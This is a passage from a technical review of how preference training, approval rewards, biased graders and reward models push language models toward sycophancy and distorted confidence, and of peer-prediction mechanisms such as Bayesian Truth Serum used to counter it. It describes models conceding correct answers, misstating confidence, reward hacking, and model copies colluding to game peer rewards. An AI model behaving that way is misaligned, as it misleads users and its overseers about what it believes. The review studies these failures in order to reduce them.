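| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 61% | 64% |
| Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 32% |

Yang and colleagues also tested agreement with opinions and flattery in personal advice. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. They acknowledge that much of the SFT data was written by frontier models that had been through preference training. Human preferences may therefore have entered indirectly at the SFT stage.

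The two results for OLMo 3 show how much the choice of test matters. Blank and colleagues found that preference training had a large effect, but not for the reason Shapira and colleagues give. A language model rated how strongly each training response endorsed the user's stance, and the preferred responses agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

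The capitulation seems to have come from the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often. Training on that half alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the smaller model's responses were preferred. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples from the full dataset did not help, so the signal appears to be spread thinly across it.

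Shapira's mechanism can therefore operate without being the main source of capitulation, and a developer cannot rule out capitulation by checking preference data for agreement with the user. Measuring capitulation after each training stage would detect it whatever the cause.

### An approval incentive on confidence

User ratings can also enter the reward directly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special instructions, with three versions given system prompts. One prompt told the model to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two told it to be agreeable. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most agreeable version 9%.

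In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The agreeable versions did not score significantly better than the default, which already often agreed with users. Naveed and Fain caution that the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a politer accuracy-first version might score closer to the default.

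Now suppose the user disputes an answer that the model believes is right with probability p, and that approval falls by b for each unit of confidence the model still expresses in it. If the reward subtracts both the Brier penalty and this loss, a model that states q expects

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) − bq

The derivative with respect to q is −2(q − p) − b, which is zero at

q = p − b ÷ 2

or at q = 0 if p is less than b ÷ 2. With p = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the best report is 0.80. Lowering the report by ten points costs 0.01 in Brier score and gains 0.02 in approval. Because the expected Brier penalty is flat at the honest report, any steady loss of approval, however small, moves the best report. Adding a correctness reward doesn't change this, because it does not depend on q.

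Under the logarithmic rule, the best report satisfies

p − q = b × q(1 − q)

For the same p and b, the solution is about 0.88. The table compares the rules for b = 0.2.

| Belief | Best report, Brier | Best report, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 90% | 80% | 88% |
| 99% | 89% | 98.8% |

The shift is roughly b divided by the curvature of the expected score. That curvature is 2 for the Brier rule at every belief p, and 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, approval therefore shifts the model's confidence least when the model is nearly certain. However, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a trainer has to cap it. Doubling the Brier penalty would halve the shift, but unless the correctness reward grew too, it would encourage confidence reward hacking, in which the model deliberately answers wrongly at zero confidence.

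### An approval incentive on the answer

Users may care more about whether the model concedes than about its exact confidence. Let r be the probability that the user's answer is right, and let the model earn a bonus B for adopting it. Under correctness minus the Brier penalty, an honest model expects p² if it keeps its answer and r² + B if it concedes, so conceding wins when

B > p² − r²

Under the correctness reward alone, agreeing with the user earns a higher expected reward when B > p − r. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, that threshold is 0.40. Adding the Brier term lowers it to 0.24, so a smaller B is enough to favour giving up the right answer.

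This is true in general because p² − r² equals (p − r)(p + r), and p + r is at most 1 since the two answers can't both be right. The thresholds are equal only when one of the two answers must be right, as in a question with two options. The difference is large when both answers are doubtful. At p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a bonus of 0.03 is enough, compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward.

A smaller Brier penalty would raise the threshold for conceding, but it would also let approval shift the stated confidence further. If the penalty has weight w, the best confidence to report is p − b ÷ (2w), and conceding earns more reward when B exceeds (p − r)(1 − w(1 − p − r)).

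| Weight on the Brier penalty | Best report when p = 0.9 and b = 0.2 | Bonus needed for a concession when p = 0.5 and r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.24 |

No weight protects both. Raising the correctness reward and the Brier penalty together does, since it makes approval a smaller part of the total.

These thresholds assume that the user is satisfied with a hesitant concession, such as "It may be Sydney, but I'd put that at 10%." If the bonus requires the model to state at least 60% confidence in the user's answer, conceding also adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to the expected Brier penalty, and the threshold rises to 0.49. The Brier term then gives more protection than correctness alone, so whether it helps or harms depends on which kind of concession users reward.

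### Outside incentives in forecasting and prediction markets

Economists and computer scientists have studied forecasters who care about more than their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will move it to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and gains from a small exaggeration only if it pushes the forecast over the threshold.

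User approval could work in the same way. Suppose a user is satisfied once the model lowers its stated confidence in the disputed answer to 50%. If the model's actual confidence is p, then under the Brier rule it gains by reporting 50% whenever the bonus for approval exceeds (p − 0.5)². That threshold is 0.01 for a model that is 60% confident and 0.16 for one that is 90% confident.

Boutilier shows that a decision maker who knows the expert's outside interest can still elicit honest reports. The decision maker adds a payment, called a compensation rule, that combines with the outside interest to form a proper scoring rule. For an approval loss of bq, the simplest compensation adds bq back. If the trainer assumes b = 0.2 but the true value is 0.3, the model still reports five points too low. Boutilier also proves limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker knows the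 interest only roughly. These limits tighten as the curvature of the score increases, and the curvature matters most near the thresholds where the decision changes.

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, analyse a prediction market with two traders. In their motivating example, a health agency buys flu vaccine according to the market's forecast, so a vaccine maker profits from pushing the forecast up. The final forecast can still contain everything both traders know. If the second trader knows about the incentive, the first can make a move so costly that it would be worth making only with genuine evidence. If the second trader is unsure whether the first has such an incentive, and the incentive is large enough, this no longer works and the market loses information.

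A reader of a model's confidence is in a similar position. If they know that rewarding approval always lowers the model's stated confidence by ten points, they can read 80% as 90%. But if only some users in training punished confidence, and the reader can't tell which kind of user the model is treating them as, 80% could mean either 80% or 90%. The comparison is limited because the vaccine maker anticipates the other trader's reaction when choosing its move, while a trained model repeats what earned the most reward.

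Other traders can also correct a manipulated price. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which half of the participants received extra money when prices were high. These participants tried to push prices up, but the others counteracted them, and prices stayed as accurate as before. When a model talks to one user, there are no other traders to make this correction.

Rewards that need no labels, such as peer prediction, also have this problem. According to *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), no peer-prediction model known at the time could handle incentives from outside the mechanism.

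### When the grader sides with the user

In the cases so far, the labels were accurate, but approval competed with the scoring rule. With a biased grader, a proper scoring rule still works as intended but rewards the wrong probability. It elicits the model's belief about which label the grader will assign, which may differ from its belief about what is true.

Suppose the grader always recognizes wrong answers. When the model is right and the user disagrees, however, the grader wrongly sides with the user 20% of the time. A model that believes its answer is right with probability 0.9 should then expect the grader to mark it right with probability

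0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

and its best report is 72%. A larger Brier penalty would only push the report towards 72% more strongly. If the developer measures calibration with the same labels, the model appears perfectly calibrated, although its confidence is 18 points too low.

If the grader makes this mistake only after an objection, the model also learns to treat objections as stronger evidence than they are. When a user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the model's confidence should stay at 90%, but the reward favours dropping to 72%. This looks like sycophancy, even though the reward has no explicit term for approval.

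The answer itself is harder to corrupt. Suppose that whenever the grader wrongly sides with the user, it marks the user's answer as right. With an error rate of e, keeping the answer earns a correct mark with probability p(1 − e), and conceding earns one with probability r + ep. Conceding wins only if

e > (p − r) ÷ (2p)

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the grader would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time to make conceding worthwhile. The Brier term doesn't change this threshold, because squaring both probabilities doesn't change which is larger. Grader bias can therefore badly distort confidence at error rates too low to make conceding worthwhile.

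A trainer who knows the error rate can correct for it, here by dividing 72% by 0.8. If the rate varies with the subject or with how forceful the user sounds, a single correction will be wrong for many conversations. The trainer could measure the bias by comparing a sample of the grader's decisions with reliable answers, separately for conversations in which the user challenges the model and those in which the user doesn't.

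### Rewards that favour confident wording

Reward models can also push confidence upwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical responses and added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models they examined gave clearly higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when human raters had rejected the response. Models also stated high confidence more often after RLHF than before it. In the approval formula, this preference for high confidence is a negative b, which raises the best report above p. A model could therefore learn to overstate its confidence when it first answers and to understate it once a user objects.

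As one of two remedies, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on good responses and for low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this lowered a Llama-3 model's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

The other remedy, PPO-C, left the reward model unchanged. It removed the confidence score from the response, checked whether the rest scored above the recent average, and then adjusted the reward in proportion to the stated confidence minus one half. High confidence therefore raised the reward for above-average responses and lowered it for below-average ones. PPO-C also improved calibration, but because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, a fully optimized model would do best to claim either complete certainty or none. The adjustment also treats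 an above-average reward as a sign of a good answer, so any bias toward agreement in the reward model would also affect the stated confidence.

It is less clear whether rewarding agreement also damages calibration when no user is present. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. The small rise in ECE mentioned earlier, from 0.097 to 0.103, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

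After a standard recalibration of all the models, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, slightly above the 0.037 of a model fine-tuned on correct answers. The paper presents this difference as lasting damage, but the original model's ECE was higher than both, at 0.060.

The training may have been too weak to show an effect. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled replies, so the reward had to overcome an existing tendency. The test also measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, while the bonus rewarded confident wording. Finally, the MMLU questions contained no user opinion, so a model that had learned to please users would have had no view to agree with.

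## How can honest answers be rewarded when the correct answer is unknown?

When a grader sides with the user, a proper scoring rule elicits the model's belief about the grader instead of its belief about the answer. Peer prediction is one way to do without a grader. It rewards each participant according to how their report compares with other people's reports on the same question, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Economists developed it for tasks such as product reviews, where there may be no correct answer.

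### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two people whenever their answers match. They can earn the full payment without reading the question if both always give the same answer, such as "true", and neither gains by switching to another answer.

Agreement payments also discourage honesty among people who have made no such arrangement. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so will hide the complaint if paid to agree with that buyer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, raise a similar objection to rewarding one language model for agreeing with another. Under such a scheme, a model that judges an answer wrong can get a higher reward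 by calling it correct.

### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser instead score a report by how well it predicts someone else's report. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good product satisfies 85% of customers and a poor one 45%. By Bayes' rule, a satisfied customer should expect another customer to be satisfied with probability 71%, and a dissatisfied customer should put this at 54%. The scheme has three steps:

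1. Each customer reports only whether they were satisfied.
2. The organizer converts the report into the forecast that an honest customer with that experience would make about another customer, either 71% or 54%.
3. The organizer scores this forecast against another customer's report, using a proper scoring rule.

A dissatisfied customer thinks that the other customer is probably satisfied, and under agreement payments would claim to be satisfied too. Under the logarithmic rule, the two possible reports have these expected scores:

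honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report of satisfaction: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

An honest report scores better even though the customer expects to be in the minority, because a false report commits them to a forecast they consider too high.

The organizer must know the common prior, the beliefs that all customers share before trying the product. Here, the prior consists of the share of good products and the two satisfaction rates. A customer's experience must also affect their forecast about other customers. Otherwise, reports of satisfaction and dissatisfaction would earn the same score.

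Honesty has an advantage of only about 0.06 in this example. Miller and colleagues point out that the organizer can scale up all the payments to outweigh the effort required or a conflict of interest. If a customer gained 0.5 from praising the product, the payments would have to be about eight times as large.

### Honesty as an equilibrium

When a proper scoring rule compares a forecast with a known outcome, an honest forecast has the best expected score whatever anyone else does. In peer prediction, honesty is usually only an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest.

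In the product example, a customer, whether satisfied or dissatisfied, should report satisfaction if the chance that the other customer will report it is above about 63%. For a dissatisfied customer, this chance is 54% when everyone else is honest. It passes 63% once about a fifth of customers claim satisfaction regardless of their experience, and the dissatisfied customer then does better by claiming satisfaction too.

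| What all customers do | Average score | Does a customer lose by being the only one to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | −0.63 | Yes |
| Always report satisfaction | −0.34 | Yes |
| Always report dissatisfaction | −0.78 | Yes |
| Report the opposite of their experience | −0.76 | No, if dissatisfied |

If everyone always reports satisfaction, customers earn more than they would by being honest, but their reports provide no information about the product. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium of the original method. The paper shows that, for questions with two possible answers, an organizer who knows the prior can choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty pays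 more than any other equilibrium.

Reporting the opposite of one's belief can also be an equilibrium. If both answers are equally common, they are interchangeable, so everyone earns the same when all reports are inverted as when all are honest. In the product example, satisfaction is more common, so a dissatisfied customer who knows that everyone else is inverting their reports does better by telling the truth.

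It is unclear how often people find these equilibria. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which participants were honest more often when paid a flat fee than when paid through peer prediction. However, the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites another study in which this problem did not appear, but that study offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

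### Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), published in *Science* in 2004, works even if the organizer doesn't know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and forecasts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score of a respondent who gives answer k as

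score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of their forecasts for that share. The respondent's own forecast for answer j is yⱼ, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the information score, which is positive when an answer is more common than respondents predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

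Suppose everyone forecasts that 45% will answer "false", and 60% do. The information scores are

"false": ln(0.60 ÷ 0.45) = 0.29

"true": ln(0.40 ÷ 0.55) = −0.32

An answer need not be the majority's to score well. If 40% had answered "false" when everyone predicted 25%, "false" would have earned 0.47.

The prediction score in the original example is the same for everyone, because they all made the same forecast:

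0.60 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.60) + 0.40 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.40) = −0.05

With α = 1, the totals are 0.24 for "false" and −0.36 for "true". Their average, weighted by the 60% of reports that were "false" and the 40% that were "true", is zero. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy note that the average is zero for any set of reports when α = 1.

Honesty is rewarded because people should treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which there is a 70% chance that 80% of people hold an opinion and a 30% chance that 10% do. Someone who holds the opinion expects 76% of others to share it, while someone without it expects 34% of others to hold it. The holder knows that the second group's lower forecasts will pull the average forecast down to about 63%. The holder therefore expects the opinion to be more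 common than people predict.

Witkowski and Parkes simplify by treating 76% as the actual share. Someone who holds the opinion then expects an information score of 0.19 for stating it and −0.24 for denying it. If the share can instead be either 80% or 10%, the expected scores are 0.13 and −0.33, so the honest answer still has the higher expected score.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

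- **A common prior.** Respondents start with the same beliefs about how popular each answer might be, even though the organizer doesn't know them.
- **Informative private signals.** Each respondent forms an opinion independently, given the true shares, and different opinions lead to different forecasts.
- **A large population.** One person's answer must have little effect on the shares, and chance differences between the shares and people's expectations must be small.

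In Witkowski and Parkes's example with only three respondents, someone who holds the opinion being asked about expects a score of −0.45 for reporting it honestly and 0.30 for denying it. The number of respondents needed for honesty to have the higher expected score depends on the prior, which the organizer doesn't know.

BTS does not rule out uninformative answers either. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts this correctly, everyone scores zero, which is also the average score under honesty when α = 1. Setting α below 1 makes the honest average positive because it gives less weight to forecasting errors. But the formula scores every answer by the same rule, so if all respondents report the opposite of their opinion and adjust their forecasts to match, they earn the same as honest respondents.

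### Other mechanisms for a single question

Witkowski and Parkes designed Robust BTS for groups as small as three. It collects the same two reports as BTS, but only for questions with two possible answers. To score Ann, the organizer uses Bob's forecast and Carol's answer:

1. If Ann answers "yes", the organizer raises Bob's forecast of the share of "yes" answers. If she answers "no", the organizer lowers it. The size of the shift is Bob's forecast or 1 minus his forecast, whichever is smaller.
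2. The organizer scores the shifted forecast against Carol's answer with a quadratic rule, a version of the Brier rule that pays between 0 and 1.
3. The organizer scores Ann's own forecast in the same way and adds the two scores.

If Bob forecasts 34% and Ann says "yes", the shifted forecast is 68%. If Ann knew Bob's opinion, her belief about Carol would always be above Bob's forecast after a "yes" signal and below it after a "no" signal, so an honest answer moves the forecast in the right direction. The quadratic rule matters because, unlike the logarithmic rule, it always gives a better expected score to the forecast closer to Ann's belief.

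If Ann holds the opinion in the earlier example, she expects a total of 1.61 from answering honestly. But if all three participants answer "yes" and forecast 100%, each gets the maximum of 2. Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge that any mechanism without trusted reports has several equilibria. They suggest setting a fixed budget and randomly excluding one participant, who receives whatever the others don't earn. This ensures that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, though some may pay the same. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends Robust BTS to questions with more than two answers.

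*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) removes the need for a forecast. The organizer publishes each answer's share of all earlier responses and pays participants for matching a peer. The payment is proportional to 1 divided by the matched answer's published share, so rarer answers earn more.

Suppose 20% of earlier customers reported a fault, and a customer who finds one estimates a 40% chance that a peer will report one too. Reporting the fault pays 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 if the peer agrees, or 2 on average. Reporting no fault pays 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 if the peer agrees, or 0.75 on average. The customer should therefore report the fault, even though the peer is more likely to report no fault.

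Peer Truth Serum requires the published shares to be close to people's prior beliefs. Seeing an answer must also raise its probability by a larger factor than any other answer's. Unlike the original method, it doesn't require people with the same experience to reach the same new beliefs. However, people can still coordinate their reports. If everyone reports a fault, each earns 5 at first, but the payment falls towards 1 as these reports accumulate in the published record.

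*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a mechanism in which a separate expert predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the resulting improvement in the expert's logarithmic score. With a common prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

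Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains an approximate equilibrium when priors differ, if enough participants and experts are drawn from the same varied population. Suppose there are four possible answers, priors differ by a factor of at most about 1.65, and one answer changes the probability of another by no more than the same factor. Their bound then requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that lying gains at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice.

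### Mechanisms that use several questions

When participants answer several similar questions, the organizer can distinguish real agreement from a habit of always giving the same answer. In a 2013 mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which Shnayder and colleagues describe, two people each earn 1 point if they agree on a shared question. They each lose 1 point if one person's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third.

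Suppose two honest people both say "yes" to 40% of shared questions, both say "no" to 30%, and disagree on the rest. They agree 70% of the time on the same question and 50.5% of the time on different questions, so they earn the difference, 0.195, on average. If both always say "yes", they agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. If both always report the opposite of their opinion, they still earn 0.195.

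This payment can fail when some answers resemble each other. Suppose participants label the emotion in a picture as joyful, happy or sad. Someone who sees joy may also expect more people to say "happy", so a payment that counts only exact matches can give them a reason to answer falsely. Shnayder and colleagues found such resemblance in the grades that students gave each other on a large online course platform.

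Their Correlated Agreement mechanism also rewards pairs of different answers that occur together more often than chance. The designer needs to know which pairs these are, but not how strongly they are correlated, and can estimate which pairs qualify from the reports if there are enough questions. No combination of strategies earns a higher reward than honesty, and answering without looking at the question earns strictly less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. If "joyful" and "happy" had the same pattern, a participant could swap them without losing any reward.

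*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) explains a general principle for such mechanisms, which is to pay people for the mutual information between their reports, meaning how much one person's report reveals about another's. Distorting a report cannot add information about a peer, so it cannot earn more than honesty. Consistently swapping "yes" and "no" earns the same as honesty because it doesn't remove any information.

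One mechanism of this kind makes honesty best whatever the other participants do, as a proper scoring rule does. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) introduced it, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues apply it to language models. For yes-or-no questions, it needs at least two participants and four questions. The organizer splits the questions into two sets and counts the four possible pairs of answers in each. The payment is the product of two determinants, one for each set, where

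determinant = (yes–yes × no–no) − (yes–no × no–yes)

If two people both say "yes" to one question in a set of two and "no" to the other, the determinant is 1. If one of them always says "yes", it is 0. Reversing all of one person's answers changes the sign of both determinants, so their product stays the same.

This guarantee means only that no other strategy earns more than honesty on average. Other strategies can earn just as much, and if the peer's answers are uninformative, every strategy earns zero on average. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are alike and that each participant treats them all the same way.

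| Mechanism | Participants report | The designer must know | Honesty is | If everyone always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | An answer | The common prior | An equilibrium | They can earn more than by being honest |
| BTS | An answer and a forecast | Nothing about the prior | An equilibrium in large groups | They earn the same on average when α = 1 |
| Robust BTS | An answer and a forecast | Nothing about the prior | An equilibrium with three or more people | They can earn more |
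| Peer Truth Serum | An answer | Shares close to the common prior | An equilibrium | They can earn more at first |
| Correlated Agreement | Answers to several questions | Which answers go together | An equilibrium that no other beats | They earn less |
| Determinant payments | Answers to four or more questions | Nothing about the prior | Best whatever others do | They earn less |

### Collusion and shared cues

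These guarantees apply to people who act separately. Participants who can talk beforehand may agree on the equilibrium that pays them the most. They might also coordinate after forming their opinions or pay each other to lie.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and sometimes bringing in an outside expert. They also show how to make the payments sum to zero, so that the participants cannot all gain by colluding. Copies of one language model can coordinate without communicating, because they have the same parameters and often see the same prompt.

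Participants can also coordinate on something they all see, such as the user's opinion in a conversation. Suppose a user suggests "yes" to half of the questions, chosen at random, and both participants copy the suggestions. They agree on every shared question but on only half of the pairs of different questions, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while honest participants earned 0.195 in the earlier example. Determinant payments have the same weakness, because their guarantee covers only strategies based on a participant's own opinion.

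Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an employee knows something about the boss's opinion. If the boss's report determines the employee's score, no scoring rule can elicit the employee's own opinion separately from that knowledge. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to address shared cues by checking a random sample of reports against the truth. An organizer could also score each answer against answers from peers who had not seen the user's message. Copying the user would then raise the score only to the extent that the user's opinion predicted those peers' answers.

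### Forecasts of answers and confidence in an answer

A BTS forecast estimates what share of respondents will give each answer, not how confident the forecaster is in their own answer. Someone may be 95% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still forecast that only 40% of respondents will say so, because many people think it is Sydney. BTS rewards the 40% forecast if it is accurate but does not collect the 95%. Two people who both answer Canberra and forecast 40% therefore get the same score, even if one is 51% sure and the other 99%.

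If the respondents are copies of one model, the forecast describes how that model tends to answer. A model that always answers "Sydney" and forecasts that all its copies will too gets a perfect prediction score while being wrong every time. In Bayesian Truth Serum, "truth" means an honest report of one's opinion, which may be mistaken.

A designer could ask participants whether they are "sure" or "unsure" of their answers and score each report against their peers' reports. Reporting confidence honestly could then be an equilibrium. But if everyone were sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, the scores would not reveal their overconfidence. To correct it, a trainer would still have to compare confidence with known answers on at least some questions.

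## Has peer prediction made language models less sycophantic?

Peer prediction has clearly reduced sycophancy in one small language model. The evidence comes from Mytsyk and colleagues, who in August 2026 trained five models with the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) as a reward. Two other projects have applied peer prediction to language models, but neither included a user who states an opinion.

### Sixty-four responses as a crowd

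BTS requires a crowd of respondents. Mytsyk and colleagues create one by sampling 64 responses from the same model to the same prompt. This suits GRPO, which already compares responses within a group. Each prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion. For example, one asks whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user says "I am from Erdenet and Erdenet is the capital." In each response, the model reasons, answers true or false, and forecasts what percentage of people on Earth would answer "true".

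The reward is the BTS score, with equal weight on an information score for answers that are more common than forecast and a prediction score for accurate forecasts. The prompt asks about people on Earth, but the score depends on the 64 responses. The researchers used the first as a stand-in for the second and did not check how well this works. The model never states its confidence in its own answer, and the study does not measure calibration.

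The dataset contains 1,000 questions on subjects such as science, health, world capitals and common myths. The researchers used 800 for training, 100 for deciding when to stop training and 100 for the final test. In the test, the model answers each question once with the user's statement and once without it, and any difference between the two answers counts as a flip. The user's statement comes before the model has answered, so the test measures deference to a stated opinion, not how the model responds when a user challenges its answer.

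### What the theorems assume and prove

The proofs treat the 64 responses as 64 people whose opinions are drawn independently from the model's beliefs about the question. Each person copies the user with probability λ, regardless of their own opinion, and otherwise reports that opinion. If half of the responses copy the user and 40% of the honest ones give the user's answer, that answer makes up 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the group.

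By the first theorem, an honest forecast maximizes a response's expected reward, whichever answer the response gives and however large the group is. A response's own answer is one of the 64, so shifting the forecast towards that answer brings a small gain. But the forecast also enters the group average that the answer has to exceed, so shifting it the other way brings a small gain too. The two effects cancel exactly when both parts of the score have equal weight.

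According to the second theorem, copying the user earns less on average than answering honestly if the group is large enough. If all the peers are honest, an honest response earns zero on average and a response that copies the user earns less. If some peers also copy the user, honest responses earn more than zero.

That average is over many questions, and copying the user can score higher than honesty on a single question. In the researchers' example, forecasts stay near 50% whatever opinion a response gives, and 90% of honest opinions match the user's view. Always copying the user then earns an information score of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honesty. If only 10% of honest opinions match the user's view, copying earns −1.61 and honesty still earns 0.37. When the two kinds of question are equally common, copying averages −0.51. The researchers consider the first case harmless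 because the model already believes what the user said.

The third theorem shows that when all responses in a group follow the same rule, no rule earns a higher information score than honesty, although reporting the opposite of one's opinion earns the same score. If all 64 responses in a group give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, each scores zero. GRPO therefore gets no training signal, and the model stays in that state.

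The theorems rank the rewards for different behaviours. They do not prove that training with GRPO lowers λ, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge.

### Results on five models

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. The researchers tested it both with the training prompt, which asks for a forecast, and with a default prompt that asks only for an answer.

| SmolLM3-3B on 100 test questions | Before training | After training |
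|---|---|---|
| Flips, default prompt | 23% | 4% |
| Accuracy with the user's statement, default prompt | 80% | 93% |
| Accuracy without it, default prompt | 97% | 95% |
| Flips, training prompt | 26% | 7% |
| Accuracy with the user's statement, training prompt | 73% | 93% |
| Accuracy without it, training prompt | 92% | 92% |

The model regained almost all the accuracy it had lost because of the user's statement. With 100 questions, a fall of 19 points has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the fall. That margin doesn't include randomness in training. The researchers trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs.

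The same reward helped most of the other models much less. Asterisks mark changes that remained significant after correcting for the paper's 166 tests. The last column shows the change in how many turns pass before the model first gives way, in a separate experiment where the user applies pressure over five turns.

| Model | Flips, default prompt (points) | Flips, training prompt (points) | Turns before giving way |
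|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0* | −18.5* | +0.79* |
| Phi-3-mini | −9.2 | −12.3* | +1.04* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.7 | −9.5 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 | −3.5 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.0 | −1.0 | +0.62* |

Llama, Qwen and Gemma show no significant reduction in flips under either prompt, though Qwen started with a flip rate of only 10% under the default prompt, which left little to improve. The Phi-3 result comes from an earlier version of the model that the researchers picked by hand, using the correct answers. Late in training, Phi-3 had settled on one answer for nearly everything, so it gave the same answer with and without the user's statement. The automatic rule would have selected that later version because it never flipped.

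The five-turn results look more favourable, but the test is easier to pass without being honest. A model can pass one of its three settings by repeating its first answer and another by always answering "false". Only the third, in which the model chooses between a true statement and a false one, penalizes a fixed answer. In that setting, SmolLM3's average rose from 2.29 to 2.89 turns, which was not significant after correction. Better formatting accounts for some of the gain, because unreadable replies count as giving way and the researchers classed 180 of 200 dialogues as readable, up from 150.

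### Copying the user or misreading the question

Some of the flips may not have been sycophancy. One test item asks whether pregnant people should take the commonly advised prenatal vitamins, and the user claims that the vitamins cause birth defects. Before training, SmolLM3 reasoned that the vitamins were necessary and that the user's statement was false, then answered "false". Mytsyk and colleagues read this as the model siding with the user against its own reasoning, but the model may have judged the user's statement instead of the question. The sampled responses about Mongolia contain the same slip. They call Ulaanbaatar the capital, reject the claim about Erdenet and then answer "false".

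The published data could distinguish between the two explanations. The user is wrong in every sample item from the dataset, so a model that copies the user should make mistakes whether the right answer is "true" or "false". A model that instead judges the user's statement will say "false" every time, which is wrong only when the right answer is "true". If the flips before training were mainly on questions whose answer is "true", the training mostly taught the model which sentence to judge.

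If users in the dataset are always wrong, the test also can't detect a model that has learned to discount everything users say, because it measures whether the model resists pressure but not how it responds when a user is right.

### Which part of the reward did the work?

Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3 with other rewards and with three methods that use correct answers. The table gives changes in percentage points.

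| Training | Uses correct answers | Flips, default prompt | Flips, training prompt for BTS | Accuracy with the user's statement, default prompt |
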